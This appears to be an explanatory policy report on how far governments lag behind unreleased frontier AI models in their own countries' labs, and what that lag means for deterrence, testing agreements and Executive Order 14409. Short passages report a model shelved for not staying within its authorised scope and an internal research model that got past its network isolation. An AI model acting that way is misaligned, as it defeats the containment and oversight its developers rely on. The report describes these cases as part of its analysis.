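# Governments' knowledge of unreleased AI models in their own countries' laboratories

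## Unreleased frontier models and what deterrence needs to know

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Private companies build these models, and their staff work with each new one for weeks or months before customers can buy access. Some models never go on sale. The strongest model in a country at any given moment is therefore probably one the public has not seen, and the government may not have seen it either. National leaders threaten, reassure and assess rivals partly on the basis of what they think their own country's laboratories have built. The information lag is the time between when a capability first exists in a laboratory and when a given official learns of it.

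Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one example. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter telling it to keep its most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from foreign nationals. According to *Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, a reportedly leaked copy of the letter covered those two models and no successor, although some reports said a successor finished training later that month. On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report that described an internal "Model 2", somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

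The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the document covered events only up to July 15. So staff were presumably working with Model 2 by mid-July, and for the next month anyone in Washington who relied on published information would have thought Mythos 5 was Anthropic's best model. Anthropic may have told someone in government earlier; the Axios account leaves that open. Anthropic described Model 2 as a modest step up, so an official who missed it was not badly wrong about the company's strength, but that official would have missed a large step too.

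### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by running vast amounts of text and code through a network and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. Nothing visible from outside the developer shows when training has finished.

The next stage is internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI testing group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) apply the term to an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because an internally deployed model already does work, such as writing code, running experiments or handling company data. The version that employees use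 can also differ from the one that customers later get. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version in-house, which complies with any request, and they may give it permissions that no customer's copy has, such as the ability to start training runs. Anyone who judges a laboratory by its product is judging an older and more restricted model than the one its employees use.

In a restricted release, the developer gives a few outside organisations access to the model. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Strictly speaking, Argon then stopped being an unreleased model, because the term covers only models that no outside customer can get. Public release is the last stage.

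Models do not all pass through these stages in order. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, so outsiders knew about it before they could use it. By contrast, Stix and colleagues record that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release in March 2023, so staff already had it when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, running on an older model. Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep every earlier model internal.

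Safety work accounts for part of the delay, because engineers have to train a model to refuse harmful requests and then test whether it does. A new model may also cost too much to run for the general public until the company has built dedicated infrastructure for it, as the America First Policy Institute explains. A company whose model can do some of the work of AI researchers may gain more by using it than by selling it, because selling it gives competitors the same tool. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) also makes this argument, and cites a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and kept for its own engineers.

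There are arguments for the competitive motive, but Stix and colleagues admit that they had little public evidence to go on. One of their examples is OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company finalised in late 2022 but made available only in early 2024, and they attribute that delay to caution. Some unreleased models are just experiments. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, including Model 2.

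By November 2026, some employees opposed release altogether for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate inside both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Such caution can make it harder for a government to keep track of its own country's laboratories, because the more dangerous a model is, the longer it may stay where outsiders cannot see it. Early access of the kind Google offered with Argon has the opposite effect, but it depends on the company offering it.

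### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. A deterrent signal is a statement or act meant to convince the rival of this, such as a public warning or a military exercise.

Suppose a rival government expects to gain G from an attack and to lose C if its target retaliates, which it believes will happen with probability p. If it expects outcome A from doing nothing, it holds back when A is greater than G − pC. If G is 10, C is 30 and p is one half, the attack is worth −5. A rival that expects to keep what it has (A = 0) will not attack. But if it fears that the other side will strike anyway, and so puts A at −8, attacking becomes the better choice, even though the threat of retaliation is just as strong.

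In this sum, C is the threat and p is its credibility. Assurance is the rival's confidence that the other side will answer restraint with restraint, which keeps A high. A threat without assurance can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

All of these quantities are the rival's beliefs, so a state can deter with strength it only appears to have, and its real strength may fail to deter if the rival does not recognize it. The state's own knowledge still matters because its leader chooses what to signal. A leader who does not know what his country's best model can do cannot tell how much harm he could inflict, so he may bluff by accident or leave a real advantage unmentioned. He may also give false assurances. For example, a president might promise in good faith that no American system could break into a rival's command networks while a laboratory's staff are using one that can. If the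 rival has a source inside that laboratory, it will notice the discrepancy but cannot easily tell whether the president was ignorant or lying, so it will trust his next promise less.

A rival could plausibly have better information than the president. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. An intelligence service could presumably obtain at least as much.

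Governments also need to know their own strength to make a threat assessment (an estimate of what a rival can do and intends to do), because the danger from a rival depends partly on the two sides' relative strength. If a Chinese model matches the latest American release, an official who knows only that release would think the two countries were level, even if the American laboratory had since built a model that put China some months behind. Officials also have to judge whether American defenders could hold off an attack that uses the Chinese model, and that depends on which models the defenders have.

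Unreleased models matter most to deterrence where the threat or the defence depends on software, above all in cyber operations. They matter less to nuclear threats, which rest mainly on warheads and missiles that a government owns and can count.

### What officials may not know, and which officials

Kwon and Casper observe that regulators have no reliable way to find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how companies use them. An official can know any two of these things without knowing the third, and each gap causes a different kind of harm.

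A government's ignorance is most complete when it doesn't know that a model exists. Its officials won't ask about the model, and will treat its predecessor as the country's best. The America First Policy Institute says that the US government has no visibility into some top developers, and cites Safe Superintelligence because the company has never released a model.

Not knowing what a model can do is harder to fix, since the developer may be unsure too. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. The remaining measures also disagreed. As thezvi reads them, Model 2 was about a month ahead on a general capability index and well ahead on a test of how far it could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. Even an official with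 the full file would have had to decide which measure to trust.

The easiest gap to overlook is not knowing how much a company uses a model, and a word like "heavily" does not give the amount. A model that a few engineers consult now and then adds little to a country's strength, whereas the same model running in a hundred thousand copies on AI research could change what the laboratory has six months later. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which shows why two countries with equally good models need not be equally strong. Benchmark scores do not include the figures that would settle the matter, such as the computing power a company devotes to internal work.

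It also matters which part of the government is supposed to know. A testing body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines models by agreement with their developers. It can learn a lot about what a model does if the developer submits it, but much less about models the developer holds back or about day-to-day use inside the company. An intelligence agency is better placed to compare a domestic model with a foreign one, and it works on classified systems that a civilian tester may never have access to. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) evidently does not see everything it would like to. In August 2026, one of its top officials said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

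The leader's advisers use what these agencies report to help him decide. They need an account of what test scores mean for a particular threat or promise more than they need the scores themselves, and they have to notice when that account is out of date. The leader needs the least detail, perhaps a sentence or two, but he is the one who speaks to the rival. What a testing laboratory or an agency's front office knows can't inform what he says unless it reaches him.

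Information about a model's capabilities can also change as people pass it on. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Twelve days later, an unnamed US official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A deterrent threat based on Warner's version would imply a much greater capability than one based on the official's. The NSA declined to comment, so the public cannot tell how the discrepancy arose.

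The episode also counts against the America First Policy Institute's stronger claim that undisclosed models, meaning those known only to a company's staff, are "entirely unknown" to the US government. Intelligence agencies were testing Mythos while Anthropic still tightly limited access to it. But Mythos was already in restricted release, and the claim holds up better for models that no one outside the company has used.

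### Why private ownership changes the problem

In a state weapons programme, the government commissions the weapon, pays for it, employs or clears the people who build it, and decides who may hear about it. Officials can keep such a programme secret from their own leader, but the state still holds the knowledge, and the leader can order them to share it. Knowledge of a frontier model starts in a company. Kwon and Casper write that this information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. They also identify a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel a company to provide it.

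A company's reasons for silence are often commercial. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, a long interval when a new model can arrive within weeks of the last. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of one report because it thought they would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. A company can defend these practices to its shareholders and still leave a president with outdated information.

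Governments can monitor technology that private firms own. Private drug developers must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where they have real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper find that AI has no equivalent arrangement that begins before release. American pre-release testing is voluntary, and the White House has not published the testing framework that officials finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

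An inspector at an AI company would also have to deal with a model that, unlike a reactor, can change substantially between visits. Kwon and Casper note that companies can retrain an internal model on their own data and connect it to other systems at any time, without the numbered versions that customers expect of a product. An accurate description of the model can be out of date within weeks, so officials who want current information have to keep asking for it.

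## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Outsiders cannot directly measure how far the companies' best models are ahead of the ones on sale. They have a few estimates, most of them rough, and the histories of some individual models. From these, they can work out roughly how wrong an official's understanding could be, though the answer depends heavily on which model the official has missed.

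### Estimates of the lead

The America First Policy Institute estimates that unreleased models were "about two months" ahead of released ones as of early 2026, but does not explain how it reached that figure. Its only example is OpenAI's o3, which was released four months after it was announced. That gap is twice the estimate, and it excludes any time OpenAI had the model before announcing it.

An independent estimate is close to the institute's. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck's median guess is that a job inside a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer among the company staff he asked was similar. The estimate covers everything that would help him make AI safer, including training methods, how companies react to warning signs, and model capabilities,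 though he thinks insiders now have little head start on capabilities. Buck talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears their rumours, so an official without such contacts would presumably gain more than 2.5 months.

The longest leads on record are older. Buck counts about seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and its release. He counts ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which existed as Q* by November 2023 and was released in September 2024. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4, which matches the six months given earlier. Six and seven months are compatible if they are counted from different starting points, but an estimate with no stated starting point could easily be a month off.

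Buck argues that competition has since pushed companies to release faster, and that OpenAI probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months now. The history of Anthropic's Mythos partly supports him. By his account, Anthropic published test results one month after its staff began using the model. The public had already heard of it by accident in late March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reviewed descriptions of Mythos that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers. One leaked draft said that training had finished, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). General customers, however, waited more than two months for access, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted form of the later Mythos 5, in June.

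An unreleased model can also be ahead in just one subject. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers expected that model to stay unreleased for months. An official who used GPT-5 that autumn may have had a fair idea of what OpenAI's models could do in general but underestimated their ability in mathematics.

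Evidence from November 2026 suggests that unreleased models are still ahead, but does not show by how many months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the company's "new frontier model" on November 17. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. A week later, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released, though her sources gave no figure.

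Two days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had given OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one, in text or code). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, measured on material it did not train on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

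In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and "a further gap to the next internal model". If he is right, OpenAI already had a better model the week it launched its new frontier model.

Log-perplexity alone is a poor measure of the lead because it covers only pretraining. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, so an official who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data and that the scores do not map directly onto tasks. Microsoft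 avoided the problem of different data by running its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft put in the same range as the base of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government could ask every laboratory to run its unreleased models on that test set.

A release narrows the gap between public and unreleased models but does not close it if the laboratory has already finished a better model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every R months and releases each one L months after finishing it. If L is shorter than R, the public is one model behind for a fraction L/R of the time. If L is longer than R, the public is always at least one model behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months apart. If it finishes models at that rate, a two-month delay before each release leaves the public one model behind about 80% of the time.

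Observers disagree about whether the lead will grow or shrink. The America First Policy Institute thinks it is probably widening, because companies now give their strongest models to selected partners before anyone else. Buck expects competition to shrink it in the near term, but expects it to grow later if one company pulls clearly ahead and no longer needs to release models to keep up. Some researchers share this second expectation. Of the 20 interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants also saw pressures towards openness, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

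Two to three months seems a reasonable working estimate of the lead for a model that a company plans to sell, but six months is more realistic for one it deliberately holds back.

### From months to capability

A delay of a few months leaves officials further behind when models improve quickly. One way to measure the gap is by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates it largely from software tasks. If the best horizon doubles every D months, an official whose information is L months old underestimates it by a factor of 2^(L/D).

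The result is sensitive to D. In August 2025 AI Frontiers gave METR's doubling time as roughly seven months, and at that rate information six months old is off by a factor of 1.8. METR's January 2026 figures for the period since 2024 imply a doubling about every three months, and several later readings give about four months. The table uses these faster rates. Its last column repeats the calculation with a capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the column assumes that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.

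| Age of the picture (L) | Horizon understated, D = 4 months | Horizon understated, D = 3 months | Epoch index points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4 times | 7.5 |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 10 times | 12.5 |

An official who relies on academic research could be ten months behind unreleased models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, found that the median paper was about 10 index points behind the frontier. That gap equals eight months of progress at 15 points a year, or nearly ten at the 12.5 points a year that the audit gives for March 2023 to April 2026. Adding two months for the lead of unreleased models brings the total to ten months or more.

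The lag also builds up in stages, as information passes from the laboratory to an agency, then to the leader, who may not use it in a signal until later still. Each delay multiplies the error. Suppose an agency learns of a capability two months after it first exists, the leader is briefed a month later, and he gives a speech a month after that. With D at four months, the three delays contribute factors of 1.41, 1.19 and 1.19, so he understates the horizon by half. If the agency had known at once, he would still be out by a factor of 1.41. Better testing agreements shorten only the first delay. A signal also becomes more outdated after he sends it, and a doctrine left unrevised for a year would be out by a factor of eight on the same trend.

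Some of the first delay may occur before the laboratory itself knows what its model can do, and a reporting duty can't shorten that part. Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects more abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

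This arithmetic assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in steps. If D is four months, the one-month lead that thezvi infers for Anthropic's Model 2 is a factor of 1.2, which is hardly enough to change what a president should say. A leader who doesn't know about a larger step will be further behind than the formula predicts.

METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks do not give reliable values above 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that level. If an official believes the best horizon is 16 hours but his information is six months old, the formula with D at four months puts the true figure at about 45 hours. That is more than a working week, and too long to check with METR's current tasks.

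A horizon four times as long does not make a country four times as strong. A model may be useless for a certain cyber operation until it can work unaided for, say, 30 hours, and adequate after that. A small error in the estimated horizon could matter a great deal near such a threshold, while a large error elsewhere might not matter at all.

### What the scores leave out

Even an up-to-date score can mislead, because the company may use the model in ways the test did not cover. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with safeguards on Fable 5 that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. An agency that tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks would have measured the safeguards as much as the model's abilities. Outside testers also cannot be sure which model answered them. Mynavi News notes that when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable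 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester pays for. The Artificial Analysis figures above use each model's highest reasoning setting, which costs $4.00 per task for GPT-6.2 Astra. A laboratory can spend far more on a problem it cares about, for instance by running many copies of a model and keeping the best answer. It can also have models direct one another. Kwon and Casper warn that this can produce behaviour that none of the models would show alone, so testing each model separately could miss it.

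In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) were at work inside the company at a time, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Even so, they come closer than any benchmark to measuring how much work a laboratory gets out of its models, which is what an intelligence analyst would want to know.

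AI has sped up Anthropic's research less than the growth in its code output suggests. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's claim that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed less than twice as fast. Presumably writing code was not the main constraint on the research. In September Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 was speeding up its research in line with existing trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that.

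If these agents eventually make research much faster, D will fall and the same delay will lead to a larger error. Information that is two months old is off by a factor of 1.4 when D is four months, and 2 when D is two months.

### Models that may never go on sale

When a company releases a model, anyone can test it, so officials can update an outdated view of what the company's models can do. If the company decides not to release it, officials have to rely on what the company tells them or what leaks.

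OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI seems never to have released it. The company did sell a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol, but Mynavi News describes November's GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the shelved model or a new one, the public got a newer top model about seven weeks after the report, so an official who had never heard of GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been badly out of date for long.

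Shelving a finished model widens the lead of unreleased models over released ones, but pausing training does not necessarily do so. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model got past its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Its unreleased models presumably did not improve during those eleven days. OpenAI has since adopted stricter safety requirements, which it says may slow its releases. The lead will grow if these requirements slow releases more than training.

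Outsiders have seen the work of some unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model that Mills still described as unreleased on November 24. She also reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so publications like these give officials evidence that a capability exists. They are much less help with the questions that matter for deterrence, because a reader of the manuscripts can't tell how often the model failed, what each result cost to produce, or whether the same model could break into a military network.

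Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gives outsiders even less information. It had released nothing as of July 2026, so the formula can't be applied because there is no product or published test from which to set a starting date for L. An official can't assume that the company is either ahead of its rivals or behind them.

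## Government testing of models before release

Officials can find out what a model does before its release if the developer lets them test it. Some American developers have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024, and since August 2026 American developers have also been able to submit models under a framework that the White House designed but did not publish. Both arrangements are voluntary. UK AISI tests models on similar terms, though the White House reportedly tried in September 2026 to delay the institute's access to American models.

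### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

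That description assumes a public release. If the memoranda follow it, a company could keep a model for its own staff without breaking its promise.

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that the US government had no pre-release review of those three companies' models until then. So for about 20 months CAISI could compare two companies' unreleased models but had to judge their competitors by their released products. Meta and Safe Superintelligence are not among the five companies with agreements.

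By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased state-of-the-art models. These are the best public evidence against the America First Policy Institute's claim that the US government knows nothing of models that only a company's staff can use. The evidence is inconclusive because NIST did not name the models, and they may have been a few days from launch.

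Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which avoids the problem of testing a restricted model like Fable 5. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which presumably lets testers use secret material, such as details of weaknesses in real government networks, without showing it to the developer.

CAISI also needs tests that models have not seen in training. Scale AI worked with CAISI to build one called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn to do well on widely circulated tests.

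Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. NIST says the agreements should also help the government understand AI capabilities and how the United States compares with other countries. A threat assessment needs this information. But NIST's announcement doesn't describe any regular report to the president or his national security staff, so the findings may stay with technical experts.

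In November 2026, two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the center could gain influence and money. Informal reports may well get news to the president faster than reports sent through the Commerce Department. They also give political staff an early chance to soften that news, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

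CAISI is short of money and has no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. The Next Web put its staff at fewer than 200, but the real number is presumably far lower, since $10 million would pay 200 people only $50,000 each and leave nothing for computing. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

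No law requires companies to give CAISI anything. Companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot demand documents or delay a release. A company can legally decline to submit a new model even if it finds that the model has a dangerous capability.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. According to the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14. Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

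Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the testing process. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet that description. A developer can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The section rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

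The rest of the order shows that the access is meant for cyber defense. Trump told agencies to strengthen their computer systems, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and patch software vulnerabilities. Officials who see a powerful hacking model a month before release can use that time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. They do not need a full account of what the country's laboratories have built, and section 3 does not provide for one. It gives the White House Chief of Staff a consulting role in designing the process, but it does not name the Director of National Intelligence or require anyone to report the results to the president.

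The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. The NSA director would have no reason to designate a model that could greatly speed up a laboratory's research but was unremarkable at hacking, even though such a model might strengthen the country more over the following year than a better hacking tool would.

The window's effect on the information lag depends on when a company's staff start using the model. Suppose they start 75 days before the first trusted partner does. A 14-day window would give the government access on day 61, and a 30-day window on day 45. The 90 days in the rejected draft would have covered the whole period. Even with the 30-day window, the government would start 45 days behind the company's staff. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in that time. These figures assume that the government gets the full window, but "up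 to 30 days" could mean as few as three.

A 30-day window would have covered most of the time between Anthropic's staff starting to use Mythos and the company offering it to selected partners. Staff had been using the model for about a month when Anthropic published test results, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* dates the offer to that April. The same window would have covered a much smaller share of the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it.

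The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make those systems a target for attackers. A rival government that breached them could learn about the models too.

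### Models that a company does not plan to release

The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so without such a plan there is no date to count from. The America First Policy Institute therefore concludes that the access and testing arrangements apply only to models that a company plans to deploy externally. They would not cover Anthropic's Model 2, however heavily the company's staff used it. The institute also warns that a developer could avoid the framework by slightly altering a model, or by arguing that it does not intend to release that version.

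The opposite reading can also be defended. The clause about models "under development" has no condition about release, so a developer could ask about a model that only its own staff will ever use. The NSA director would almost certainly need somebody to run the classified benchmark on a model before judging it, which suggests that officials would get at least some access at this stage. If so, they could learn of an internal model soon after training ended.

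The America First Policy Institute considers it unclear whether the clause involves access or testing, and has proposed three ways to close the gap. Even if the clause is read generously, the government might learn only that a model had passed the threshold on a certain day. Kwon and Casper distinguish development from internal deployment, and by that distinction a finished model that staff already use may not count as "under development".

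Both clauses describe things that developers "would be able to" do, so under any reading of the order, Anthropic may show Model 2 to others but does not have to. The dispute over the wording mainly affects what a cooperative company thinks officials want from it.

A company also has to consider what officials might do with the information. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order and three days after the launch of Fable 5. The letter's ban on foreign users included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. A similar order on an internal model could therefore stop much of a company's research staff from using its best tool, and the surest way to avoid such an order is not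 to tell officials about the model.

Developers also have reasons to cooperate with testing. RUSI argues that giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and that a developer officials have already labelled a supply-chain risk, as they did Anthropic, would struggle to refuse. These pressures are strongest for companies that want to sell to the government, and a laboratory with no product has less to gain by volunteering.

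### What is known of the August 2026 framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, and the White House briefed companies on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, and that only developers and researchers who needed the criteria would get them.

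Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies run the review.

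This definition does not mention a planned release, so an internal model could fit it. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and a model that a company will never launch has no launch-ready version. For models that do go on sale, officials following this approach test roughly what customers will get, after the company's staff have worked with earlier versions.

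During the 30-day review, submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during that time. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's staff could not freely use their own model while the government evaluated it. If so, the framework would be the only American testing arrangement that restricts internal deployment.

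Under that rule, a laboratory that relies on its newest model for research would lose up to a month of that work, so it would do better to submit the model late, once a successor was ready, or to declare it internal and not submit it. The rule would then leave the government with older information. The quoted words could also mean that the limits apply only to the copy under review and staff can keep using the others, in which case the company would lose little work.

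The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Nolan notes that this exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The government probably loses little information by exempting them, since Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to send the NSA an unreleased model under any rules. But the exemption also means that officials would first see an American open-weight model on the same day as everybody else, including rival governments.

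Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. If so, it may change who in government sees a model more than when they see it. Under the order, the NSA, which can compare models with what it knows of foreign ones, decides which models matter, and Commerce only has to be consulted. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, objects that this kind of decision belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA's role helps deterrence if its analysts pass on what they learn. The public accounts do not state the threshold, list the trusted partners, or explain who briefs the president on the results.

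### What the White House Accord adds

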